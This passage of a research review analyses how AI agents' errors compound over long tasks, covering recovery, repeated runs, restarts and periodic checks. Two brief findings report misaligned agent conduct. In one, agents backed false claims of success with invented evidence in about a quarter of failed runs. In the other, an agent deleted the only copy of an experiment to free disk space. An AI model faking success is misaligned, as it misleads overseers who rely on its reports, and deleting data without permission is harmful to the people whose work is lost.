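Only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air do worse than predicted, and GLM-4.5 Air's shortfall is smaller than its margin of error. A factor of four is also too small, because short tasks take at most 5 minutes and long tasks take at least 30, making them at least six times as long. With the sixth power instead of the fourth, all ten models do better than predicted.

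About half of the models fall below the prediction on medium tasks, but the researchers assumed that these tasks were only twice as long as short ones. Medium tasks take 5 to 30 minutes, and a typical one is probably several times as long as a typical short task.

On average, the models completed 76.3% of short tasks, 59.8% of medium ones, 50.5% of long ones and 52.1% of very long ones. A constant failure rate per minute would have produced a clear drop between the last two groups. In these tasks, the time a person needs is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight actions from an agent, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25.

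Khanal and colleagues also see signs of persistent errors in runs that ended before the agent finished the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But the rise could equally be because the first part of a very long task is harder.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) directly controlled the number of steps in 10,664 runs of artificial tasks, using nine models, most of them released in 2024. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by looking up each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, but succeeded 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. Based on the result for eight links, the product rule predicts 76% at sixteen, so this model's success rate fell much faster than the rule predicts. However, the results are erratic. The far smaller Qwen2.5-7B succeeded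 7% of the time with four links but 33% with sixteen, when its success rate should have fallen if errors simply accumulate.

Across the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal concludes that agents become more likely to fail as a run goes on. But part of the drop may come from counting the same error at several steps. In another task, the agent tracks several account balances, and a balance that is wrong at step 5 is still wrong at step 6 unless the agent corrects it.

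Mittal's projections to other benchmarks are unreliable. They give 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100, supposedly by applying the product rule to an average step success rate of 0.61. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and a step success rate that gave 42% at 8 steps would give about one success in 50,000 at 100. Averaging the curves of strong and weak models could produce such a slow decline, but no single step success rate would describe the averaged curve.

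In Mittal's study, shortening the agents' history made success fall faster as the number of steps grew, the opposite of what Sinha and colleagues found with Gemma3-12B. The tasks may explain the difference. To update a running sum, the model needs only the last total and the dictionary, so deleting old turns removes errors without removing anything it needs. Mittal's agents lost earlier work that they still needed. Deleting the history of the flight booking would likewise remove both a misread price and the fourteen prices that the agent had read correctly.

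### What agents do after a mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs on existing benchmarks in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution.

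An identifiable first mistake appeared in 1,122 runs. The agent still solved the task in 343 of these, or 30.5%. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged the mistake, according to language models that read its later reasoning. When agents did notice, an error message had usually alerted them. They caught the mistake without one in only about one run in seven. About 43% of the failed runs contained no identifiable first mistake.

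Recovery depended strongly on the kind of work. After a mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. The overall figure is close to the lower one because terminal runs make up nearly three quarters of the collection. Software agents recovered more often even though they were worse at noticing mistakes, overlooking 76% of them. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but could not recover from it. Rahman and colleagues attribute the software agents' success to feedback, since a failing test shows that something is wrong and a passing test confirms the repair. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers describe their findings on recovery as directional.

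Agents were 11 to 14 times as likely to make an error right after a wrong step as after a correct one. In the software runs, the error rate was 40.4% after a wrong step and 3.0% after a correct one. In the terminal runs, the rates were 58.1% and 5.3%. Self-conditioning may not be the cause, because hard tasks produce many errors close together, and an agent that repeats a rejected command makes two errors from one misunderstanding.

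When errors cluster, multiplying average success rates can underestimate the chance of a flawless run. Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, with the two rates from the software runs. Over a long run, about 4.8% of steps are wrong, so average accuracy is about 95%, as in the booking example. Multiplying that average over 50 steps gives an 8.6% chance of a flawless run. The actual chance is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, because a step that follows a correct one succeeds 97% of the time and the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. For a given average error rate, then, persistent errors make flawless runs more common, the reverse of the argument in *Beyond pass@1*.

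In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own. An agent can keep taking correct steps after an earlier error has made them useless. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,794 runs in a terminal, describes an example. The agent was supposed to build a website inside a repository, a folder managed by the version-control program Git. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed it was in the repository and wrote every page of the site outside it. It learned that something was wrong only at step 23, when its attempt to save the work in Git failed.

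For each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators identified the decisive error, the first visible sign of trouble, and the point after which the agent never got back on course. Half of the decisive errors had happened by step 7, and half of the first visible signs had appeared by about step 16. The decisive error left no time for a repair in 39% of the runs and three steps or more in 44%. These repair times are based on what the agents did, so a better agent might have rescued some of the runs later.

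Unchecked assumptions were the most common cause, behind 31% of decisive errors. One agent read a message that the program "sudo", which grants administrator rights, was not installed. Although it had the evidence it needed, the agent wrongly concluded from the message that it lacked permission to create a folder, so it created the folder in the wrong place.

Only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly after the point of no return. In 24%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps fixing something that had not caused the problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent backed a claim of success with invented evidence, usually starting after the point of no return.

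Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs, and agents typically needed five steps to recover. Successful and failed runs contained visible signs of error about equally often (74% and 72%). Among the runs with visible signs, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This suggests that acting on these signs matters a great deal, but doesn't prove it, because some tasks have errors that are easier to understand and repair.

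Rahman and colleagues' annotators found a mistake in only about 30% of the solved runs, compared with the 71% above, because they used a stricter definition that leaves out small errors an agent quickly corrects. The two studies agree well on a comparable measure, the share of runs with an error that still succeeded. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, about 433 successful runs and all 1,184 failed ones contained an error, so that share was 27%. Rahman and colleagues found 30.5%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate samples, since both studies relied heavily on the same terminal benchmark and shared five models.

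An agent can also cause damage while completing a task, and pass-or-fail scoring will still count the run as a success. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space, deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and went on to complete its task.

### Adding repair to the product rule

A model with three states shows how much recovery is worth. At any point the agent is on track, in error or lost. While it is on track, it makes an error with probability e at each step. It repairs a share c of its errors and returns to the track. After the remaining errors it is lost, and the task fails. The chance that a step leads to failure is therefore e(1 − c), and

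P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With no repairs, c is zero and this is the original product rule. For the booking agent, with e = 0.05 and n = 50, the formula gives:

| Share of errors repaired (c) | Fatal errors per step | Success over 50 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7.7% | 13.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 16.8% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 28.2% | 27 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 77.8% | 138 |

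An agent that repairs 80% of its errors does as well as one that makes a fifth as many errors and repairs none. Its chance of success still falls exponentially as the task gets longer, but more slowly than without repairs. The benefit also grows as repair improves. Raising the share of errors repaired from zero to 50% adds about 14 steps to the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 69.

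The 27% and 30.5% from the two studies are not values of c. They are shares of runs, and an agent that repairs its first three errors but not its fourth still fails. The results of Zhao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of c itself. In their data, 34% of runs succeeded, and 29% of those contained no error, so about 10% of all runs were flawless. In the model, the share of flawless runs is (1 − e)ⁿ and the share of successful runs is (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. For small error rates, dividing the logarithm of the second by that of the first gives 1 − c:

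1 − c ≈ ln(0.34) / ln(0.10) ≈ 0.47

The agents therefore repaired about half of their errors. Without repairs, only the 10% of runs that had no errors would have succeeded. The estimate treats all the runs as equally long and difficult, which they were not, so it gives only an order of magnitude. At this repair rate, the booking agent would complete about 28% of its bookings.

The value of c also depends on the kind of error. If the agent enters a return date earlier than the departure date, the airline's website rejects it, and the agent can correct it at once. If the agent misreads a baggage allowance, the website accepts the booking and nothing reveals the error. Averaging c over both kinds of error hides this difference, and raising c for errors the website rejects doesn't help with those it accepts.

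The formula overestimates the chance of success for two reasons. Repairs take extra steps, in which the agent can make more errors or run out of time. A repaired error may also remain in the text that the model reads, where self-conditioning can make further errors more likely. Suppose the booking agent repairs 80% of its errors, but the first error it repairs doubles its error rate for the rest of the run. Its chance of success then falls from 60.5% to 46%. If the thinking models in the running-sum test are a good guide, newer agents may avoid this problem. It is unknown whether they do in real work, because nobody in these studies planted errors in the history of an agent doing a realistic task.

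### How can errors increase while the hazard rate falls?

Sinha and colleagues, like Mittal, found that step accuracy fell during the runs they studied, whereas Hamilton's fit to METR's results suggests that the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. These findings are compatible because step accuracy usually covers every step, including those an agent takes after it can no longer succeed, while the hazard rate covers only runs that can still succeed.

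Suppose the booking agent, which repairs 80% of its errors, gets half of its steps wrong once it is lost. The first step goes wrong in 5% of runs. After 50 steps, about 40% of runs are lost, and the next step goes wrong in about 23% of all runs. The average error rate across all runs has more than quadrupled, even though the hazard rate has stayed at 1% per step.

Other effects do change the hazard rate. It rises during a task if a long text lowers accuracy even without earlier errors, as happened with the smaller models in the running-sum test. A mixture of easy and hard tasks pushes the measured rate down, as in the earlier bookings example, and this can outweigh a rise within every task. If the error rates of the easy and hard bookings (1% and 9% per step) both doubled steadily over the 50 steps, the hazard rate measured across all bookings would still fall from 5% to about 2%.

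The early decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues found do not show whether the hazard rate falls within a task. Half of these errors happened by step 7, although the typical failed run lasted 27 steps. A constant hazard rate would also produce mostly early errors, because every run goes through the first steps and fewer runs are still on track later. The decisive errors came at step 12 on average, and a constant rate with that average would put half of them within about 8 steps. To detect a change in the rate, researchers would have to take one task at a time and divide the number of decisive errors at each step by the number of runs still on track at that step. Zhao and colleagues have only about 20 runs of each task, nearly all from different combinations of model and software, which is too few to tell.

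## Do runs fail through many small slips or one step the agent cannot do?

An agent may fail a long task because of a slip, an error at a step it usually gets right, or because of a blocked step, one it gets wrong on every attempt. A single score is consistent with both explanations. An agent that completes 20 of 100 tasks may have a 20% chance of completing each one, or it may always complete the same 20 and never the other 80.

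Running every task ten times separates the two cases. An agent with a 20% chance on each task has an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts at it (0.8¹⁰), so it completes about 89 of the 100 tasks at least once. An agent that can do only 20 of the tasks still completes only those 20. In the flight booking, an agent that slips at 5% of steps has a 55% chance of at least one correct booking in ten attempts, while an agent that cannot work out the discount never books the right flight.

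People often infer a missing ability from a single attempt per task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, concludes that competence at sub-skills does not reliably lead to success on whole tasks. It cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4 produced an acceptable travel plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. But a model that met each of ten independent constraints 60% of the time would also meet all ten in only 0.6% of its plans. GPT-4 may have lacked an ability that the whole plan required, but failures on individual constraints could produce a gap this large on their own.

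### Blocked steps also make success fall with length

*A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (Sourbut, 2026) treats a task as a random draw of subtasks from a large pool. The agent can do most of the subtasks in the pool but not all. Longer tasks contain more subtasks, so they are more likely to include one the agent can't do. If the agent can do a share q of the pool, the chance that it can do all n subtasks in a task is qⁿ.

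The product rule applies here too, with q in place of the step success rate. If the agent can do 95% of the subtasks in the pool, it can complete 7.7% of tasks with 50 subtasks. Ord's half-life curve therefore fits METR's results equally well whether runs fail through many small slips or through one subtask the agent cannot do. Sourbut's best guess is that the share of impossible subtasks shrinks as developers train models on more data relevant to the work. He acknowledges that an agent may succeed at some subtasks only some of the time.

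Slips and blocked steps can also occur together. The table shows three agents, each attempting 100 different tasks of 50 necessary steps.

| Share of steps that fail | Tasks completed per attempt | Completed at least once in ten attempts | Completed in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% slips | 7.7 | 55 | 0 |
| 4% blocked, 1% slips | 7.9 | 13 | 0.1 |
| 5% blocked | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

The first column of results is nearly the same for all the agents. The number of tasks an agent completes at least once shows how many are blocked by a step it cannot do, and the number it completes every time shows how much it slips.

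### 150 coding tasks, eight runs each

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software. Automatic tests check whether the agent's fix works. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download, with thinking switched off and a limit of 100 steps.

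The agent succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have completed about 7 tasks all eight times and failed no task all eight times. It actually completed 77 tasks all eight times, failed 28 all eight times, and had mixed results on the other 45.

Differences in length are too small to explain this. The runs lasted 61 steps on average. To succeed nine times out of ten at that length, an agent can make a fatal error at only about 0.2% of steps, whereas a 3% success rate implies fatal errors at nearly 6% of steps. No run could exceed 100 steps, so the tasks the agent never completed must have contained much harder steps.

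This unevenness changes what the product rule predicts for longer tasks. If every task were doubled by adding an equal amount of the same work, the average success rate would fall from 68% to about 63%, which is also how often two runs of the same task both succeeded. Squaring the 68% average gives only 47%, because it ignores that the rule applies to each task separately and that a task the agent always completes stays at 100%. For tasks eight times as long, the average would be 51%, while raising 68% to the eighth power gives 5%.

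Eight failures in a row do not prove that a task is impossible. As *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) points out, an agent with a 10% chance of success fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. In Shen and colleagues' data, 28 tasks had no successes and 8 had exactly one, which is about what 36 tasks with a 3% to 4% chance each would produce. A task with fifty steps, each with a 93% success rate, would have roughly that chance even though the agent could do every step.

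Running a task more times can help show which kind of failure is responsible. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. A modified agent then tried each of those 83 tasks eight more times and completed only 7 of them. If it had had a 10% chance of success on each run, it would have completed about 47. Most of these tasks were therefore impossible or nearly impossible for the agent.

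Some tasks are impossible for every agent because the grading is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question. Automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong, but about 30% of those 52 answers were correct and differed from the official answer only in form, such as using "and" instead of "&".

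### Restarting a failed run from the middle

Repeated runs show which tasks an agent can complete, but not where a failed run went wrong. To find out, Shen and colleagues reconstructed the state of the computer at different stages of a failed run. At each stage, they gave the agent its recorded history so far and let it continue many times, with fresh random choices and the remaining step budget. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success from that stage, which the researchers call the prefix value.

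They started with eight continuations every five or ten steps. Where the chance of success dropped sharply, they tested the steps in between, and at both ends of the largest drop they raised the number of continuations to 32. They also looked for a point of no return, after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. Each curve took an average of 331 continuations.

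The method gives no information about tasks the agent never completed, because its chance of success on them is near zero from the start. The researchers therefore chose failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes. About a quarter of the runs they tried to replay did not reproduce exactly, mostly because the commands printed random values. This left 47 failed runs from 18 tasks.

In 17 of these runs, a single drop, which the researchers call a cliff, accounted for at least half of the loss. The other 30 were erosions, in which the chance of success fell in several smaller drops. In one cliff, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Nine of 32 continuations started after step 5 succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided the bug was in a different part of the code and began searching there. None of 32 continuations succeeded after that. In an erosion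 involving the mathematics library SymPy, the agent's chance of success was about 75% at step 5 and gradually disappeared over about 20 steps while it pursued a wrong idea.

A cliff differs from a step the agent cannot do. The agent that turned to the wrong part of Matplotlib's code completed the same task in other runs, so it was capable of choosing correctly. The largest drop came 28% of the way through the typical run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first change to the code, and at 81% of these steps the agent only read something. The error was usually in what the agent concluded from its reading.

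The erosions don't fit the simplest form of the product rule, in which every error is fatal. Under that rule, the booking agent's chance of success starts at 7.7%, rises to 27.7% after 25 correct steps, and falls to zero at the first error, so every failure would be a cliff. In most of the 47 runs, errors seem to have lowered the agent's chances without ending them. The proportion of erosions is uncertain because many points were estimated from only eight continuations. The shrinking step budget also contributed to the decline, since 31% of the continuations ran out of steps. When the researchers retested ten of the runs with the full budget at every point, eight kept the same shape.

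### What a restart is worth

If a run has taken a wrong turn, starting again may be better than continuing. Shen and colleagues looked for the first point at which a fresh start with the remaining steps was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. According to a calculation from the recorded runs, restarting there would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming that nobody restarts a run that was going to succeed. In a check with 240 real restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing.

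The gain from restarting supports the view that runs fail through small slips on these tasks, since a fresh start would not help with a step the agent cannot do. Restarting is much less useful as a way to run agents, because anyone who can run hundreds of continuations to find the restart point could attempt the whole task many times instead. Restarting every run at step 10, without any measurement to choose that point, lowered the success rate by 7 points.

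Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, looked for a signal that takes less compute in 147,002 runs of coding agents. They trained several kinds of predictor on the first 20,000 tokens of each run. The predictors did no better than chance at telling apart successful and failed attempts at the same task. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, letting a run continue worked better than restarting it in all four combinations of model and software. In one combination, the success rate was 46% with no restarts and 42% with restarts guided by a predictor.

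### Judges and annotators rarely find the costly step

Shen and colleagues also used the curves to test the first mistakes that people or models mark when they read a failed run, as in the study by Rahman and colleagues. They gave four OpenAI models the instructions from that study, along with the 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones. The researchers then directly tested 95 different steps that these judges had marked in the failed runs, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop, and the two newest judges also found a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs.

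A human annotator with a background in software engineering labelled 40 of the runs. The annotator was much less prone to false alarms, marking a mistake in only 1 of the 10 successful runs. But the agent's chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from the annotator's labels. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, marked no mistakes in successful runs, but the chance of success did not fall at 9 of the 12 steps tested from its labels.

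The comparison somewhat understates the labels' accuracy. In simulations, the researchers' own method found the exact step with the largest drop in success rate only 28% of the time. With 16 continuations on each side of a label, it would also miss many small drops. A marked step may also be a real error that the agent would usually have repaired. Still, restarting at a judge's label lowered the estimated success rate by only 3 to 8 points, so the labels are a poor guide to when a particular run is lost.

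The annotators' labels may be more reliable on average. The decisive errors they marked for Zhao and colleagues typically came about a quarter of the way through a run, close to the 28% found by the restarts.

### Repeated runs of other agents

The split between tasks that an agent nearly always completes and tasks it almost never completes also appears in the runs that Srinivasan and colleagues analysed, where outcomes clustered strongly by task. They found an intraclass correlation between 0.71 and 0.82. This measure is 0 if knowing the task doesn't help predict the outcome and 1 if all attempts at a task end the same way. The same calculation for the main agent of Shen and colleagues gives 0.75.

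Studies of stronger models have mostly used only three or four runs per task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested agents on 69 tasks in which they had to keep building on their own code. *GameLogicBench* (2026) used programming tasks from video games, and *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) used about 3,000 tasks with scientific software. The table compares the number of tasks each agent completed at least once with the number expected if all tasks had been equally hard. The last column gives the share of failed runs that were on tasks the agent completed in another run, which means they can't be explained by a step the agent cannot do.

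| Agent and tasks | Runs per task | Average success | Tasks completed at least once | Expected with equally hard tasks | Failures on tasks it completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 68% | 81% | 100% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 34% | 57% | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, multi-step coding | 4 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, multi-step coding | 4 | 10.1% | 27.5% | 35% | 19% |
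| Qwen3.8-Max, video games | 3 | 45.4% | 62.5% | 84% | 31% |
| GLM-5.2, video games | 3 | 34.7% | 48.6% | 72% | 21% |
| Kimi K3, video games | 3 | 34.7% | 51.4% | 72% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, scientific software | 3 | 15.8% | 27.9% | 40% | 14% |

Every agent completed fewer different tasks than it would have if all the tasks had been equally hard. The last column gives minimum values, because additional runs would reveal more tasks that the agent can sometimes do, so rows with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

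Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon fail in different ways. Claude succeeded in a larger share of its runs, but Gemini completed slightly more tasks at least once. Gemini's result is fairly close to what we would expect if it had the same chance of success on every task, so slips could explain much of its low score. Claude mostly succeeded repeatedly on a small group of tasks and failed the rest every time. On 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded.

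GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had the same average, but GLM-5.2 completed 22% of the tasks in all three attempts and Kimi K3 completed 15%. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete or ambiguous instructions, reports a similar difference between GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3. Under one type of ambiguity, both completed 49.0% of the tasks at least once, but GPT-Sol completed 25.5% in all three runs and GLM-5.3 completed 31.3%.

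Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task and found low consistency throughout, even though they had removed deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. An agent that fails the same task every time also scores as fully consistent, so high consistency can reflect a step the agent cannot do as well as reliability.

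Task results alone can't show whether an agent could have done the step it got wrong. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) provides some direct evidence. It tested 12 models on 73 simulated aircraft emergencies, each with a prescribed procedure, running every task three times. When a model left out a step in a failed run, the researchers checked whether it had performed that step in either of the other two runs. The models had done so for 44% to 89% of their omitted steps, and 10 of the 12 had done so for more than half. Most of the omitted steps were therefore ones the model could do. The rest may have been steps it could not do, or steps it could sometimes do but left out all three times.

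### How much of a low score do slips explain?

Slips explain a substantial part of agents' failures, but often less than half. Of the 380 failed runs of the main agent that Shen and colleagues tested, 156 (41%) were on tasks it completed at least once. The other 224 were on the 28 tasks it never completed. Steps the agent could not do, or work that was much harder in general, explain those failures better than an ordinary rate of slips does. About two thirds of the smaller agent's failures were on tasks it never completed.

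Some of the errors in the 41% are slips only in a loose sense. The agent may have got the decisive step right in only a quarter of its attempts, as seems to have happened with the Matplotlib bug. Such a step falls between a slip and a step the agent cannot do. Another attempt may well succeed, but the agent fails the step too often for a calculation that multiplies a uniform 95% or 99% success rate across all steps to describe it well.

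These proportions come from two models of one family, both with thinking disabled, on one benchmark. The restart curves cover only the small group of tasks with mixed results. For frontier agents, the repeated runs give only lower bounds on the share of failures that blocked steps cannot explain, and nobody has restarted their failed runs in this way. To find out why agents never complete certain tasks, researchers would also need to check whether runs on those tasks go wrong at the same step each time.

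The software around the model can also block a step. Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs of Qwen3.5 with two agent programs on the same 7,102 tasks. The model completed 47% with one program and 33% with the other. A model that never completes a task with one set of tools may complete it with another.

The best way to raise a low score depends on what causes the failures. The second agent in the table of 50-step tasks, with 4% blocked steps and 1% slips, completes 7.9% of its tasks. Eliminating every slip would raise this to only 13%, while making every blocked step as easy as the others would raise it to 60.5%.

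## Why does checking intermediate steps stop the multiplication?

The product rule assumes that nobody repairs an error. A check breaks this assumption because someone or something other than the agent inspects the work so far and either repairs what is wrong or returns the agent to the last correct state. Checks remove errors, save the work finished before an error, and keep later steps from building on a wrong result. These effects usually occur together, but each has different arithmetic.

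### Removing errors

Suppose a colleague checks every step of the flight booking and fixes 80% of the errors. The step success rate then rises from 95% to 99%, and the chance of a correct booking rises from 7.7% to 60.5%. The agent would get the same result by fixing 80% of its errors itself, but agents often overlook their own mistakes.

Even with the colleague's help, a long enough task will usually fail. In a task of 500 steps, the agent would make 25 errors on average and the colleague would miss five of them, so the chance of success would be less than 1%.

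### Saving finished work

Now suppose the colleague catches every error but checks the work only once every m steps. If there is an error, the agent redoes every step since the previous check. The booking will eventually succeed, so the question is how much work it takes.

The agent gets a stretch of m steps right with probability p^m. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, the agent needs 1/q attempts on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six with a die. The agent therefore needs 1/p^m attempts at each stretch. Every attempt costs the full m steps, because nobody notices an error before the check, so a stretch costs m/p^m steps. A task of n steps has n/m stretches, which gives

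expected work = (n/m) × (m/p^m) = n/p^m

For the booking, with n = 50 and p = 0.95, the formula gives:

| Steps between checks (m) | Chance that a stretch is correct | Expected steps of work | Total if each check costs as much as a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 53 | 105 |
| 5 | 77.4% | 65 | 78 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 84 | 92 |
| 25 | 27.7% | 180 | 187 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 650 | 663 |

The chances still multiply within each stretch, but not across the whole task. The task length, n, is no longer in the exponent, so the expected work grows exponentially only with the gap between checks. If the booking grows to 100 steps and the colleague still checks every ten, the expected work doubles from 84 steps to 167. With a single check at the end, it rises from 650 steps to about 16,900.

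Checking every step isn't always best, because checks take time too. If a check takes as long as one of the agent's steps, the best gap between checks is about four steps when each step has a 95% chance of success, and between nine and ten steps at 99%. Slower checks make the best gap longer.

How soon the agent learns of an error also matters. If the booking agent noticed each error immediately and started again from the beginning, it would need 240 steps on average instead of 650, because it would waste no steps after the error.

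### Simon's two watchmakers

Herbert Simon used a similar calculation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on, so his business prospers while Tempus's fails.

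If there is a 1% chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding a part, Tempus finishes only about 44 watches per million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but he finishes nine out of ten assemblies he starts. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch.

An exact calculation gives about half that. Tempus must add about 2.3 million parts for each finished watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of roughly 2,000. Simon's figure is higher because he counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts reach all ten.

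The watchmakers know at once when a phone call has made them lose their work. An agent's error can stay hidden until the next check, which wastes more work. If the watchmakers made hidden flaws at the same 1% rate and found them only on finishing an assembly, Tempus would have to put in 23 million parts per watch and Hora about 1,230, so Tempus would take almost 19,000 times as long.

Simon wanted to explain how complex organisms could have evolved in the time available. He argued that stable intermediate forms make evolution much faster, though he warned readers not to take the numbers seriously. Stability matters for agents too. An agent still has its verified list of prices and baggage allowances if a later step fails, but it may lose a half-completed payment form if the airline's website clears it after ten minutes.

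### Keeping later steps from building on an error

Studies of imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert, show what can happen without correction. The system learns only from situations the expert got into, but when it acts alone, its own mistakes can take it into situations the expert never faced. For example, a program that learned to steer from a good driver may not have learned how to recover once it has drifted to the edge of the road.

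In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that if a learner makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the expert would encounter, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. Independent mistakes would add up to only Tε. The total can grow with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any step and then cause mistakes at every remaining step.

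With an error rate of 0.1%, an agent whose mistakes are independent would make 0.05 mistakes on average over 50 steps and 0.1 over 100. If every step after the first mistake also goes wrong, the averages are 1.3 and 4.9, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. At the booking agent's 5% error rate, the square law no longer holds over 50 steps, because T²ε is 125 and the agent can't make more than 50 mistakes. But an agent that got everything wrong after its first mistake would still make 32 mistakes on average, compared with 2.5 if they were independent.

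If any error ruins the booking, these extra errors don't change the 7.7% success rate, but they increase the amount of work someone has to fix. If a colleague checked the work every ten steps and repaired every error, the average would fall from 32 errors to 12. When the gap between checks is fixed, the number of errors grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than the square of its length.

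*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner performs the task, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on these answers together with all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. This teaches the learner what to do in situations its own mistakes lead to, such as drifting to the edge of the road.

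If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its mistakes add at most uTε to the total penalty over T steps, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the learner performs the first few steps and the expert does the rest, giving the learner one more step adds a mistake with probability ε, and that mistake adds at most u to the penalty. Summing over all T steps gives uTε.

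The result depends on whether the expert can recover from a mistake. If the expert can do so within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the original T²ε.

Error that grows with the square of the task's length is a worst case, and later work found it easier to avoid than researchers had thought. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a learner that only copies recorded demonstrations can also keep the growth linear under certain conditions, if its training uses a logarithmic measure of error. In that case, correcting the learner in situations it reaches itself has no guaranteed advantage without further assumptions about the learner.

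Correction still seems to help language models. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that as a run went on, a smaller coding model drifted further from the situations a stronger model typically encounters. They let the smaller model start each run and switched to the stronger one at a random point within the first 30 turns. They then kept the runs whose final code passed the tests and trained the smaller model on the stronger model's part of those runs. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rates of two model sizes by 14% and 13% relative to ordinary imitation.

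In one of these runs, the smaller model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The stronger model then took over and found and fixed it, without being told that another model had written the earlier turns. The first 29 turns wasted time but left the task recoverable, so u was small.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, obtained a similar result with a version of DAgger in which a teacher model took some of the turns, but fewer as training went on. This version beat the best alternative by 3.9 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 3.6 points for one with 8 billion. The alternative also trained the model on situations the model had reached itself, so these figures don't measure the benefit of that training.

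These methods all correct a model during training, whereas a check corrects an agent while it works. The experiment with planted errors is more direct evidence for checks. There, Sinha and colleagues found that models that did not write out their reasoning were more accurate at turn 100 when their history contained no mistakes. Correcting a wrong result may therefore make later steps more reliable too, provided the mistake is also removed from the text the model reads.

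### A million moves without an error

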